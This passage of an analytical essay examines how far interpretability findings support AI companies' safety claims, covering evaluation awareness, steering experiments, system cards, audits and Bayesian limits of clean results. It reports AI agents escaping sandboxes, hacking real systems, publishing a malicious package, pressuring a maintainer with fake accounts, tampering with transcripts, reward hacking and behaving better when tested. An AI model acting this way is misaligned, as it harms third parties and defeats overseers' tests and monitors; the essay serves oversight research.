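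Probes can cover far more text. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, which is getting a high score by cheating on a task, and describes probes that detect it. Probes are trained on examples, so somebody must first identify some cheating by other means. A probe could then find cases reviewers missed, but it is less likely to reveal a kind of misconduct nobody has thought of.

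The most serious incident of 2026 could have tested these tools on a natural flaw. In July, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their sandboxes and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators from the evaluator METR and from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, points out that the words "activation" and "interpretability" don't appear in METR's 91-page report. METR couldn't run the main model involved, and it found that agents had successfully tampered with about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, each time on a small scale. Evidence from inside the model would have been valuable, but it is uncertain whether the available tools could have supplied it. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had written in December 2025 that most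 techniques work poorly with large models, complex environments and long chains of thought.

Testing from outside may also be getting harder. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The auditing game used a variant of Claude 3.5 Haiku, so its results could understate how much an investigator with only the outputs would miss in a current model.

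## What do AI companies tell the public on the strength of these findings?

AI companies describe most of their safety testing in system cards, documents published alongside a new model. In the 2025 card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic wrote that its tests included some from mechanistic interpretability "for the first time". Its April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview has a separate part for "white-box" analyses, which use a model's weights or activations.

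AI companies make four kinds of public statements based on this work, which need very different evidence. Rung numbers refer to the ladder from reading information in the activations (rung 1) to showing that a mechanism is absent everywhere (rung 5).

| Statement | What it takes to support it | What a reader may wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|
| "We can see X inside the model" | Researchers can read X from the activations (rung 1) | The model uses X |
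| "X caused this behaviour" | Changing X changes the behaviour (rung 2) | X is the main cause, or the only one |
| "We looked for Y and did not find it" | The search would probably have found Y if it were there | Y is absent (rung 5) |
| "The risk is low" | A judgement about the model's abilities, its tendencies and the safeguards around it | Researchers looked inside the model and found it safe |

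### Seeing a suspicion

Many of Anthropic's statements about what it can see inside its models concern evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, good test results are weak evidence of how it will behave in use.

In the 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic wrote that the model's internal representations "appear largely able to distinguish evaluations from real usage". Taken literally, this is a fairly weak rung 1 claim. Test prompts differ from ordinary requests in length, tidiness and subject, so a probe could separate the two groups even in a model with no concept of a test. Anthropic added that evaluation awareness had so far had only modest effects on behaviour, which is a causal claim that reading activations cannot support.

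Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic used natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in sentences, in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. They reported "cases where Claude believed, but did not say, that it was being evaluated". In one case, the test gave the model information that an engineer called Kyle was about to replace it and was having an affair. The model did not blackmail him and wrote nothing about being tested, but a description of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

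Nobody can observe what the model believed, as the researchers acknowledge, so the claim rests on indirect checks. The best check was to steer the model towards or away from the idea of a test without changing the prompt. Making the prompts more realistic gave weaker support. For example, the researchers had Claude rewrite a multiple-choice chemistry question as a message from a chemist who had just made the compound and wanted help identifying it. Across eleven evaluations, these rewrites lowered the rate of descriptions that mentioned a test or left it the same, although several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

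These experiments support a comparison, that the model represents the idea of a test more strongly in some situations than in others. They don't support a figure for how often it believes it is in one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues make this point themselves and call their counting rule arbitrary. Under that rule, one mention of a test among 50 descriptions is enough to count a transcript. If each description has an independent chance p of mentioning a test, then

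share of transcripts counted = 1 − (1 − p)^50

A share of 20% requires a p of only about 0.45%, or one description in 225. With 500 tokens per transcript, the same model's share would be 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. Mentions probably cluster in real transcripts, which would shrink the difference, but a percentage like this still means little unless readers know how it was calculated.

The wording for the general public was bolder. Anthropic's announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), describes it in the full title as turning "Claude's thoughts into text" and says that activations encode those thoughts. The technical paper published the same day warned that the descriptions the method produces often contain false claims. A reader who saw only the announcement's title would expect something much closer to a transcript.

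### From seeing to causing

The Sonnet 4.5 card describes the best-known case of a company changing a model's internals and reporting the effect on its safety tests. According to *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*, an article on the news site Transformer, Anthropic's researchers found that features for concepts such as "fake or suspicious content" grew stronger during training. These features were active when the model read a series of emails designed to tempt it into blackmail. When the researchers suppressed them by steering, the model mentioned being tested much less often and in some cases misbehaved more.

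The steering behind such results can be very simple. In the Opus 4.6 audit, for instance, the researchers recorded activations on a prompt stating that the model was undergoing testing and on a matched control prompt, and subtracted one from the other to get the steering vector:

v = h(test prompt) − h(control prompt)

In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, said the successful method in the Sonnet 4.5 work was to "subtract the difference in activations on a single pair of prompts". He said attempts at near-complete reverse engineering had been useless for this purpose.

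The Sonnet 4.5 experiment reaches rung 2. Some of the model's good behaviour on those tests depended on representations that the researchers could suppress. This matters because the tests were part of the argument for releasing the model. The experiment is weaker evidence that the model behaved well because it thought it was in a test. A feature for fake or suspicious content would presumably also help a model notice a fraudulent email from a real customer, so suppressing it may worsen the model's behaviour simply by making the model more gullible. Steering with random vectors wouldn't rule this out, because they wouldn't make the model gullible in the same way. The rate of misbehaviour under steering also doesn't estimate the rate in ordinary use, where nobody is suppressing these representations.

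Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a small experiment that ties a representation to a choice more closely. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but put a formula in the system prompt that rewarded even ones. Without the formula, the model always gave an odd number. With it, the model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, though the reward did appear in the descriptions of its activations. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in those descriptions, converted the edit into a steering vector, and applied it at a single token of the system prompt. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, and a random vector had less effect.

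In the rhyming experiment, the edit could have worked just by making the word "mouse" more likely. Here the edit contained neither a number nor any mention of oddness, so it seems to have changed how the model treated the formula. This is good evidence, but only for one artificial prompt, and the researchers warn that the behaviour is brittle even there.

According to *Overview*, a set of notes on the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic claimed that white-box analysis found that positive emotions make the model act impulsively, while negative ones make it more cautious. The word "make" would be fair for a steering result, in which researchers strengthen an emotion's representation and count rash actions. But such a result would not show that positive emotions explain the rash actions the model took in testing without steering.

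### Forty-three per cent

The November 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model, also includes an interpretability result on evaluation awareness. Anthropic gave an investigator interpretability tools and had it review transcripts from an automated audit of the model's behaviour. A judge then scored each transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more meant that the readouts connected the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice or action. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, reports that Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more on 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

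Anthropic defined the top of this scale causally, as awareness that the model "lets … shape a substantive choice". But a judge assigns the scores by reading readouts and text. If a description mentions a test just before the model declines to cheat, the judge may reasonably connect the two, even though the model might have declined without suspecting a test. To find out, researchers would have to suppress the awareness in those transcripts, as they did for Sonnet 4.5, and see whether the choices change.

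cheema's main complaint is that the card gives little or no estimate of how awareness changes behaviour, in either direction or size. This matters for anyone trying to correct the audit's results. Suppose the audit found misconduct in 2% of transcripts, and awareness had prevented all misconduct in the 43% where it shaped a choice. All the misconduct would then have come from the other 57%, at a rate of 2 / 0.57, or 3.5%. If the two groups of transcripts were otherwise alike, 3.5% would be the rate for a model that never noticed a test, which isn't a dramatic correction. But the model may well be most suspicious of the scenarios that would otherwise tempt it most, and then the true rate could be far higher. Readers of the card can't tell which of these is closer to the truth.

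An outsider roughly estimated the missing effect within two days of the release. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the LessWrong user peralice put models in an environment designed to tempt them to cheat. Telling the models, in one added line of the prompt, that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%.

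peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers one environment and one very blunt hint. Telling a model that it is in a test is also different from letting it work this out. Still, the direction of the effect is the worrying one, because it implies that an audit the model recognises would make it look more honest than it is. This result required no access to the model's internals. A white-box score can show where a model seems to suspect a test, but the size of the effect has to come from comparing what the model does with and without the suspicion.

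### Explaining a real incident

In autumn 2026, Anthropic used interpretability to help explain how its own models came to attack real computer systems. It described four incidents, all during "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model has to retrieve a secret from a target machine. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but because of a misconfiguration they did.

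Anthropic had disclosed three of the incidents on July 30, writing that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. It based this on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning written out before acting, in which Claude repeatedly called the internet a simulation. After a longer investigation, the company withdrew the claim and wrote that it "should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed".

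The incident that worried the company most involved Claude Mythos 5. The model registered an account on PyPI, the public repository for Python software, after finding an email provider that PyPI had not blocked. It then published three versions of a malicious package. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.

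Most of the case against the model's stated belief came from resampling, in which the researchers restarted the model from a chosen point in the transcript, changed the evidence it saw, and recorded what it did next. When the evidence made it clearer that the environment was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but did not meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed individual tool outputs from the incident to fresh copies of Mythos 5, without the preceding context. These copies were much more likely to recognise that the outputs came from a real system. The company concluded that the model had been reckless and had read the evidence in a way that favoured carrying on.

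Interpretability had a much smaller part, and Anthropic's main conclusions would stand without it. The company wrote that its analyses of activations "weakly suggested" that in some cases the model's statements might be inconsistent with its internal state or overstate its confidence. Analyses of an unreleased research model involved in another incident weakly suggested that it had rationalised evidence to pursue the task. This wording is unusually restrained and fits what the methods can show.

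A related investigation supports this. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) recounts that in July 2026, Mythos 5 also took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs of a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Here the testers had deliberately enabled internet access. In the most serious run, according to AISI (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. When AISI first reported on its tests, its researchers wrote that they didn't yet know how far the agent had believed it was in a fictional scenario, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), and it would have been better if Anthropic had been as cautious five days earlier.

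Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, then studied the case for the institute by replicating the evaluation in simulation and questioning the model. Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. It also attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. These findings closely match Anthropic's account of the PyPI incident, and the methods behind them use the model's text and actions. Järviniemi and colleagues also found similar results in models from other providers.

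Better internal evidence would have been useful in the PyPI case. Anthropic found that its new offline monitors, which review a model's written reasoning after the fact, would have missed the incident because the reasoning led them to conclude that nothing real was at stake. A tool that could reliably detect when a model's activations contradict its written reasoning would not have this weakness, but the internal evidence so far is only weakly suggestive, and only in some cases.

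### Looking and not finding

Anthropic also wrote in its report on the four incidents that it had found "no evidence" that the models had worked together, tried to escape oversight or pursued aims of their own outside the exercise. How much this shows depends on whether the company's search would have caught such behavior.

The first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, relied on AI agents to find the relevant material, and it missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth incident. Anthropic noticed the gap in August while assembling records for the evaluator METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million (1.9%) that were flagged. This search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

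Checking that the second search finds the known cases is the right test, but there are only four. A search that caught only half of all such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time (0.5⁴). The people who designed the search also knew what the four looked like, so incidents of an unfamiliar kind would be easier to miss. The search is still fairly strong evidence for incidents that leave visible traces, and much stronger than the first.

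The claim about goals is harder to support in this way, because a model with a further goal might do nothing in the transcript that reveals it. A search of the model's activations, the natural alternative, can also miss the goal without any sign that it has. In the auditing game with a planted goal, if a team had trained its autoencoder on the later layer, it could have truthfully reported that it had looked for the idea behind the goal and found nothing.

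System cards do not always word claims of absence as carefully as "no evidence". One section of the Mythos Preview card is headed "Ruling out encoded content in extended thinking", which refers to hidden messages in the model's written reasoning. The phrase "ruling out" belongs to rung 5. Anthropic placed this section among its tests of the model's ability to evade safeguards, separate from the white-box analyses.

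Mythos 5 is the clearest example of why claims that a model lacks a problem need caution. In its launch announcement, Anthropic cited an automated assessment and described the model's level of misaligned behaviour as "low, and similar to that of Opus 4.8". A few months later, the company acknowledged that its auditing before release had not revealed misalignment as severe as it found in the incident. The attack took place in one of the exercises that the company regularly runs before a release, so the evidence was probably already in its records. Anthropic said its tests had never included a cybersecurity exercise that both mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its scope. When it built one, it found that Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time.

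### "Low" and "very low"

Companies' statements about overall risk do not rest on any single experiment. In July 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 noted that the company had assessed Fable 5, its most capable general-access model, as posing "very low alignment risk". In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 stated that "the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low" and referred readers to an August risk report for the reasoning. METR later reviewed that report.

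Anthropic raised its rating from "very low" to "low" during the two months in which it disclosed that its models had attacked real systems and the AI Security Institute published its own incident report. The new public evidence in that period was what models had written and done, and none of the interpretability findings in earlier cards had led the company to raise the rating. So outsiders have little reason to think that a "low" rating reflects what researchers saw in the model's activations.

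The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews system cards at length, tentatively agrees that the risk from Mythos 5.2 remains low. But in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes Anthropic's marginal judgements about risk categories as "a function of vibes". He says staff gather a lot of data and then decide how they feel about it, though he thinks this mostly leads to good decisions. He also complains that nobody has said what higher number on the biological tests would have triggered the next threshold. The same complaint applies to interpretability. Readers of the card cannot tell whether Anthropic would still have called the risk low if its judge had connected test awareness to a choice in 60% of transcripts rather than 43%.

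### What the researchers say about their own field

The same companies describe the science behind these statements more modestly. On the home page for its interpretability research, Anthropic says of large language models that "nobody really knows how they work internally". This is consistent with the company's narrower claims, because researchers can detect a model's suspicion that it is being tested without understanding most of the model. But it makes the phrase "Claude's thoughts into text" harder to take literally.

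In an April 2025 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set a goal for interpretability to be able to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. That year is about to begin, and the published results are well short of the goal. Even with neuron readings, the auditor in Shone and Dunlap's experiment got a quarter of its audits wrong. Auditing before release also missed the problem in Mythos 5, at a time when white-box analyses were already common in Anthropic's system cards.

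In December 2026, Lindsey announced that the interpretability team was turning towards current safety work. This doesn't necessarily mean giving up on Amodei's goal of "reliably" detecting "most" problems, since detecting a problem doesn't require a complete explanation of the model. But meeting that goal would require finding problems that nobody has noticed yet, and the new work, such as explaining particular incidents, mostly begins with behaviour that somebody has already noticed.

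Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, it gave up full reverse engineering as its main aim in favour of methods it can test on practical tasks. According to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him, Nanda thinks the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead because he sees no path to a deep and reliable understanding of what AI systems are thinking.

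The DeepMind team used the Sonnet 4.5 experiment, from a competitor's system card, as a case study of the new approach. Two of its reasons bear on how far such results can support public claims. First, steering was worth trying because the usual remedy for evaluation awareness, more realistic test data, is very hard to make convincing enough in the long run. Second, the team treated Sonnet 4.5 mainly as a stand-in for much more capable future models, where it ultimately wants to suppress evaluation awareness. A reader of the system card would instead take the result as a finding about the product.

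Anthropic appears to base more of its public safety claims on model internals than OpenAI or Google DeepMind do, although the evidence for this comparison is thin. DeepMind's statements about pragmatic interpretability concern research strategy and make no safety claim about its Gemini model. METR's report on the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face didn't mention activations, whereas Anthropic's report on its own incidents included an analysis of activations. But outsiders who couldn't run the main OpenAI model wrote METR's report, and Anthropic's staff wrote Anthropic's, so the difference may reflect access more than company policy.

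### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can check Anthropic's methods much more easily than its findings about Claude. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released the code for training natural language autoencoders, trained versions for popular open models, and a website, run with Neuronpedia, where anyone can try them. Experiments on open models could cast doubt on the reports about Opus 4.6 if the descriptions turned out to be mostly guesswork, but they could not confirm that Opus 4.6 suspected a test on any given prompt. Confirming that requires Opus 4.6's activations, which Anthropic has not released.

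The company also chooses which examples to publish. The Kyle conversation and the rigged formula show that the method can produce striking readings, but nobody outside Anthropic can draw a random sample of readings from the same audit and count how many are wrong. The figures in the system cards are less selective because they cover whole sets of transcripts, but outsiders depend on the company's judge model and scoring rules for them, and cheema found the wording about Mythos 5.2 too confusing to tell how prevalent evaluation awareness actually was.

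Anthropic has opened up more of its incident investigations. It published the full transcript of the PyPI attack, so anyone can check whether the model's reasoning ignored evidence as the company describes. It also agreed to an independent investigation by METR, initially for eight weeks, with access to further transcripts and to employees, who may share confidential information. METR had much less access when it evaluated Mythos 5.2 before release. It relied on API access, which lets a tester send prompts and read replies, and on some information from the company, which could also review and edit the summary (METR, 2026). That evaluation covered the model's ability to do AI research, so it did not check the white-box findings in the same system card.

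Outsiders can still test a white-box claim if it implies something about behaviour. If awareness of a test shapes Mythos 5.2's choices in 43% of audit transcripts, making the same scenarios more realistic should change what the model does in many of them. An outsider who can prompt the model could count how often that happens, but would first need the audit's scenarios.

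## How much do such findings support a claim that a model is safe?

To call a model safe is to claim, among other things, that it has no hidden goal or trigger that would lead it to do serious harm. Most interpretability findings show that a mechanism exists, such as the "Texas" step between "Dallas" and "Austin". No number of such findings can show that some other mechanism is absent.

Amodei hoped that interpretability would close this gap. In the essay where he set a goal for 2027, he wrote that people can discover jailbreaks, prompts that get past a model's safeguards, only by trial and error. If they could look inside the model, he wrote, they might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically. Blocking all of them would require knowing how the model responds to every possible prompt, which no current method can establish.

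In practice, safety arguments rely on searches that found nothing. Finding no flaw is some evidence that there is none, unless the search had no chance of finding one. It is good evidence if the search would probably have found a flaw that existed.

### What a clean result is worth

Let p be the chance, before any test, that a model has a hidden flaw. Let d be the detection rate, the share of flawed models in which a method raises an alarm, and f the false alarm rate, the share of sound models in which it raises one. By Bayes' theorem, the chance of a flaw after a clean result is

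p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Suppose that 10% of models have a flaw (p), and that the method detects 60% of flawed models (d) and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones (f). Of 1,000 models, 100 have a flaw, and the method misses 40 of them. It also passes 855 of the 900 sound models. So 40 of the 895 models that pass have a flaw, and a clean result lowers the estimated probability of a flaw from 10% to about 4.5%.

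If the method catches only 20% of flaws but never raises a false alarm, it passes 80 flawed models and 900 sound ones. The chance that a model that passes is flawed is then 80/980, or about 8.2%, only slightly below the 10% before the test. But every alarm this method raises is real, compared with 57% (60 of 105) for the first method. A tool can therefore be excellent for finding problems and still offer almost no reassurance when it finds none. This may explain some of the disagreement about interpretability, because enthusiasts tend to cite what the tools have found, while sceptics tend to cite what they could have missed.

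With a prior chance of 10% and no false alarms, the detection rate has to be very high before a clean result means much:

| Detection rate | Chance of a flaw after a clean result |
|---|---|
| 20% | 8.2% |
| 60% | 4.3% |
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 99% | 0.11% |

Researchers can estimate a method's detection rate by planting flaws and counting how many it finds. To be 95% confident that the rate is at least 91%, they would have to plant 32 flaws and find all of them, since 0.91³² is just under 0.05. For a rate of at least 99%, they would have to plant 299 and find them all. Shone and Dunlap's 58 flawed adapters would have been enough to support the 91% figure if their auditor had found every flaw.

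Even a perfect score on planted flaws would give the detection rate only for flaws like those. Nobody has a comparable collection of natural flaws, and one would be hard to assemble because it couldn't include flaws that every method has missed. A detection rate based on known natural flaws is therefore likely to be too high.

The prior is no better founded. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that no settled methods exist for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. With the rates from the first example, a clean result takes someone with a prior of 1% to 0.4%, and someone with a prior of 30% to 15%. They can agree on what the test adds without agreeing that the model is safe, but only if the developer publishes the method's error rates. Cotra complains that companies' claims about risk are currently too imprecise to verify or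 disprove.

### How a search can miss a flaw

A search of a model's activations finds a flaw only if the prompts trigger the mechanism behind it, the tool covers the part of the model where that mechanism operates, and a person or another model recognises the mechanism as a flaw. If each step has a 50% chance of success given that the earlier ones succeeded, the search detects an existing flaw 12.5% of the time, and finding nothing lowers a 10% chance of a flaw only to 8.9%.

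Barez and colleagues worry most about coverage. They imagine a team that examines 30% of a model's computation and finds no deception circuit. If the circuit were equally likely to lie anywhere, the detection rate could be at most 30%, so finding nothing would lower a 10% chance of a flaw to no lower than 7.2%. Real circuits usually spread over many parts of a model, so the team might find a piece of one, but a piece is harder to recognise.

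In their other example, a safety team gives a model extra safety training. The team then examines the 1,000 sparse autoencoder features that seem most relevant to malicious behaviour, finds that none contributes to deception, and concludes that the model has become safer. But a feature with a harmless description can also contribute to deception. Choosing features this way is arguably worse than choosing them at random, because it leaves out the features whose descriptions are most misleading.

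Barez and colleagues call the resulting false confidence perhaps the most insidious risk of mechanistic interpretability. A developer who has never looked inside a model knows that its internals are unchecked, but one whose analysis found no problems might relax other safeguards. The model could then be more dangerous than if nobody had run the analysis.

The coverage problem is worse when researchers study a stand-in for the model. A transcoder may produce nearly the same output as an MLP block but compute it differently, so the block can contain a mechanism that the transcoder lacks. Barez and colleagues conclude that a team studying the transcoder can report only that it did not find the mechanism there, which they consider far from a useful guarantee.

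Even careful reverse engineering leaves doubt about whether an explanation is complete. Barez and colleagues give the example of small networks trained on group operations, a kind of calculation from abstract algebra. Researchers proposed an explanation of the learned algorithm in 2023. Others argued in 2024 that it was incomplete and offered an alternative, and in 2025 a third team showed that both explanations were incomplete. The task had an exact mathematical definition and known right answers, which deception in a large language model lacks.

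A search also covers only the inputs that people try. Activations exist only when the model runs on a prompt, so if no prompt contains a trigger, the search cannot observe the activations it would produce. Tools can also fail unnoticed on unfamiliar text. A steering vector that stops having an effect produces no error message, and a monitor whose feature no longer tracks its concept raises no alert, just as when the model is behaving well. Barez and colleagues recommend measuring such tools continuously on live data and deliberately attacking them to see when they fail.

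They also recommend that a team report finding no deception circuit among, for example, the components whose estimated effects were in the top 10%, rather than claim that none exists. This tells readers where the team looked. But readers also need to know how often a deception circuit would have components in that top 10%, and nobody has measured this.

### When the model changes

A clean result applies to one set of weights. Developers keep training models after testing them, and customers train open models further. Suppose a clean result has lowered the chance of a flaw to 4.5%, and every later update has a 1% chance of introducing a new one. After six updates, the chance is

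1 − 0.955 × 0.99⁶ ≈ 10%

which is where it stood before the test.

Testing again after every update would help, but it can take a lot of computation. An old set of cross-layer transcoders may no longer match the new weights, and Barez and colleagues note that training them for a model with 9 billion parameters can take thousands of hours of processor time. Neuron descriptions are easier to reuse, since Shone and Dunlap found that those written for an original model still applied after finetuning.

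Retraining models that fail a check can also make passing it weaker evidence of safety, because retraining may hide a flaw from the method without removing it. Suppose 100 of 1,000 models have a flaw, and the method catches 60 of them. If retraining removes the flaw from 30 and only hides it in the other 30, all 1,000 models eventually pass, but 70 of them (7%) still have the flaw. If the developer had instead discarded every model that failed, 4.5% of the remaining models would have the flaw.

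It is realistic to assume that training may hide a flaw, since most of the unlearning methods that Shone and Dunlap tested appeared to hide knowledge without removing it. Barez and colleagues give the example of a team that reports completely removing a deception circuit when a backup pathway has taken over. They also warn that if developers use interpretability tools widely, capable models may learn to represent information in ways that are hard to analyse. Behavioural tests have the same weakness, since according to Cotra it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game the alignment benchmarks that companies report.

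### Why METR agreed that the risk was low

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is the most detailed public example of a safety argument that has to deal with these problems. The 186-page report covers misalignment, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. Its misalignment argument has eight claims. The most relevant here are that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that the company's safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from most other kinds of misalignment. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on LessWrong, interprets this as an argument that absence of evidence is evidence of absence.

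Anthropic supports the claim about pervasive misalignment with four kinds of evidence: experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to produce misalignment, an examination of how it trained the current models, and its alignment assessment, the set of tests for misaligned behaviour. It calls the misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" based on each kind of evidence and "very unlikely" overall.

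Several weak pieces of evidence can add up to strong evidence, but only to the extent that they are independent. If earlier models seemed safe mainly because earlier alignment assessments found no problems, a flaw the assessments can't detect would undermine two of the four pieces of evidence at once.

Neither the eight claims nor the four limitations that Anthropic lists mention interpretability. Anthropic's earlier report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 did include a section called "Exploratory interpretability investigations", as one of several supports for the claim that the model could not undermine its own alignment assessment. In the August argument, interpretability would most naturally contribute to the alignment assessment, since Anthropic's audits before release have included white-box work. It would be one input to that assessment, which is one of four supports for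 a single claim.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was indeed low as of July 2026, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to the safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

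The review by Jurkovic and colleagues was relatively lightweight. They relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they judged the argument without repeating any of the experiments. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but it made no redactions, and METR didn't change its conclusions while Anthropic reviewed the text.

It may seem odd to accept a conclusion and reject much of the argument for it. The two judgements fit together because the risk has two factors:

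risk = (chance of a serious flaw) × (chance that a flawed model causes a catastrophe)

Suppose, for illustration, that the first factor is 10% and the second is 1%, because the model isn't capable enough to do much damage. The risk is then 0.1%. A clean result that lowers the first factor to 4.5% lowers the risk to 0.045%. Both figures might count as low, so the test makes little difference to the verdict. If a later model is capable enough to raise the second factor to 20%, the risk is 2% without the test and 0.9% with it, so the quality of the test matters a great deal.

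Alignment tests and interpretability bear mostly on the first factor, whereas METR relied mainly on the second. METR would therefore still largely agree with Anthropic if Anthropic had no interpretability evidence. The agreement also holds only for a short time, because models are becoming more capable. Cotra doubts that anyone can confidently bound the risk even over months, since AI systems that improve their successors might suddenly produce far more powerful ones.

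METR (2026) had reached a similar conclusion in March, when it reviewed the report on Opus 4.6. It accepted that the risk was very low but warned that the alignment assessment might have missed some kinds of misbehaviour.

### Nanda's argument against relying on interpretability

Writing in a personal capacity, Nanda (2025) says in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* that he does not expect current lines of research to produce highly reliable ways of evaluating or monitoring superintelligent systems, with or without interpretability. He still considers interpretability a valuable tool and worth investing in, as one layer of defence among several.

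He gives several reasons for doubting that interpretability can be highly reliable. The methods make errors, and researchers can't easily tell how large the errors are because they have no ground truth to compare the results with. It is also difficult to prove that deception is absent. The lack of ground truth seems the most fundamental of these problems. Even a method with a high error rate can support a safety argument, but only if people know the rate and can allow for it, as in the calculations above.

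Nanda is equally pessimistic about testing from outside, because a sufficiently intelligent system could recognise the tests and get around them. He objects that some people reject behavioural tests because a deceptive model could pass them, yet treat interpretability as the only right approach without asking whether it could meet the same standard. In *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, he says he no longer expects interpretability to guarantee that a system isn't deceptive, and he doesn't think anything else will either.

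His conclusion concerns high reliability and superintelligent systems, so it doesn't imply that the tools are useless on current models. In the full 80,000 Hours interview, he said he had been won over by probes, which are simple and boring but work. He also thought that if developers got the early stages right, they could be "pretty confident" that a system was not sabotaging them.

*Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* argues that almost anything people want to do with interpretability, particularly countering deceptive models, is probably better done without it. Recent results give this view some support. For instance, Barez and colleagues report that activation oracles have not clearly improved the performance of AI agents that investigate other models. But the general claim is too strong, because auditors with neuron readings have since identified planted flaws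 that never appeared in the outputs they were given.

A reader commenting on Nanda's post *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* doubted that anyone could convince other people that an AI was deceptive without evidence from its behaviour. This matters because assurance is evidence offered to others. But an internal finding can lead to behavioural evidence. If a neuron reading suggests that a model changes its behaviour in 2027, an investigator can write prompts dated 2027 and show everyone the results. When an internal examination finds no problem, there is no such behaviour to show, so outsiders have to trust the method.

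### Do internal and behavioural tests miss the same flaws?

The best reply to this pessimism is that one imperfect test can add a lot to another. If two methods each catch 90% of flaws and their errors are independent, only 1% of flaws escape both. Nanda makes a version of this argument when he says that internal and external methods together are more robust than either alone. Barez and colleagues likewise recommend several safeguards of different kinds.

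The benefit depends on how often the internal test catches flaws that the behavioural test missed. Take the first example again, where a clean behavioural test lowers the chance of a flaw from 10% to 4.5%. An internal test with the same 5% false alarm rate then comes back clean as well:

| Share of the missed flaws that the internal test catches | Chance of a flaw after both clean results |
|---|---|
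| 90% | 0.5% |
| 60% | 1.9% |
| 20% | 3.8% |
| 5% | 4.5% |

If the internal test catches 60% of all flaws and its errors are independent of the behavioural test's, it also catches 60% of the flaws the behavioural test missed, and a clean result lowers the chance of a flaw to 1.9%. But a test with the same overall rate could catch nearly all the flaws already visible in behaviour and only 5% of the others, in which case a clean result would add almost nothing. The internal test can still help if its errors aren't strictly independent, and one designed to catch what behavioural tests miss could do better than independence predicts.

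A simple experiment can measure how often behavioural and internal tests miss the same flaws. Researchers plant 100 flaws and have separate investigators look for each one, some using only behavioural tests and others only internal ones. If each method misses 40 flaws and the misses are independent, both should miss about 16 of the same flaws. If they miss 30 of the same flaws instead, they share many blind spots, and the internal tests have caught only 10 of the 40 flaws that the behavioural tests missed.

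The closest available data come from Shone and Dunlap's audits, which failed 60% of the time with outputs only and 25% with steering and neuron readings added. Assuming the extra evidence never turned a correct answer into a wrong one, it corrected 35 of every 60 failures (58%), and the neuron readings corrected 14 of every 39 that remained after steering (36%).

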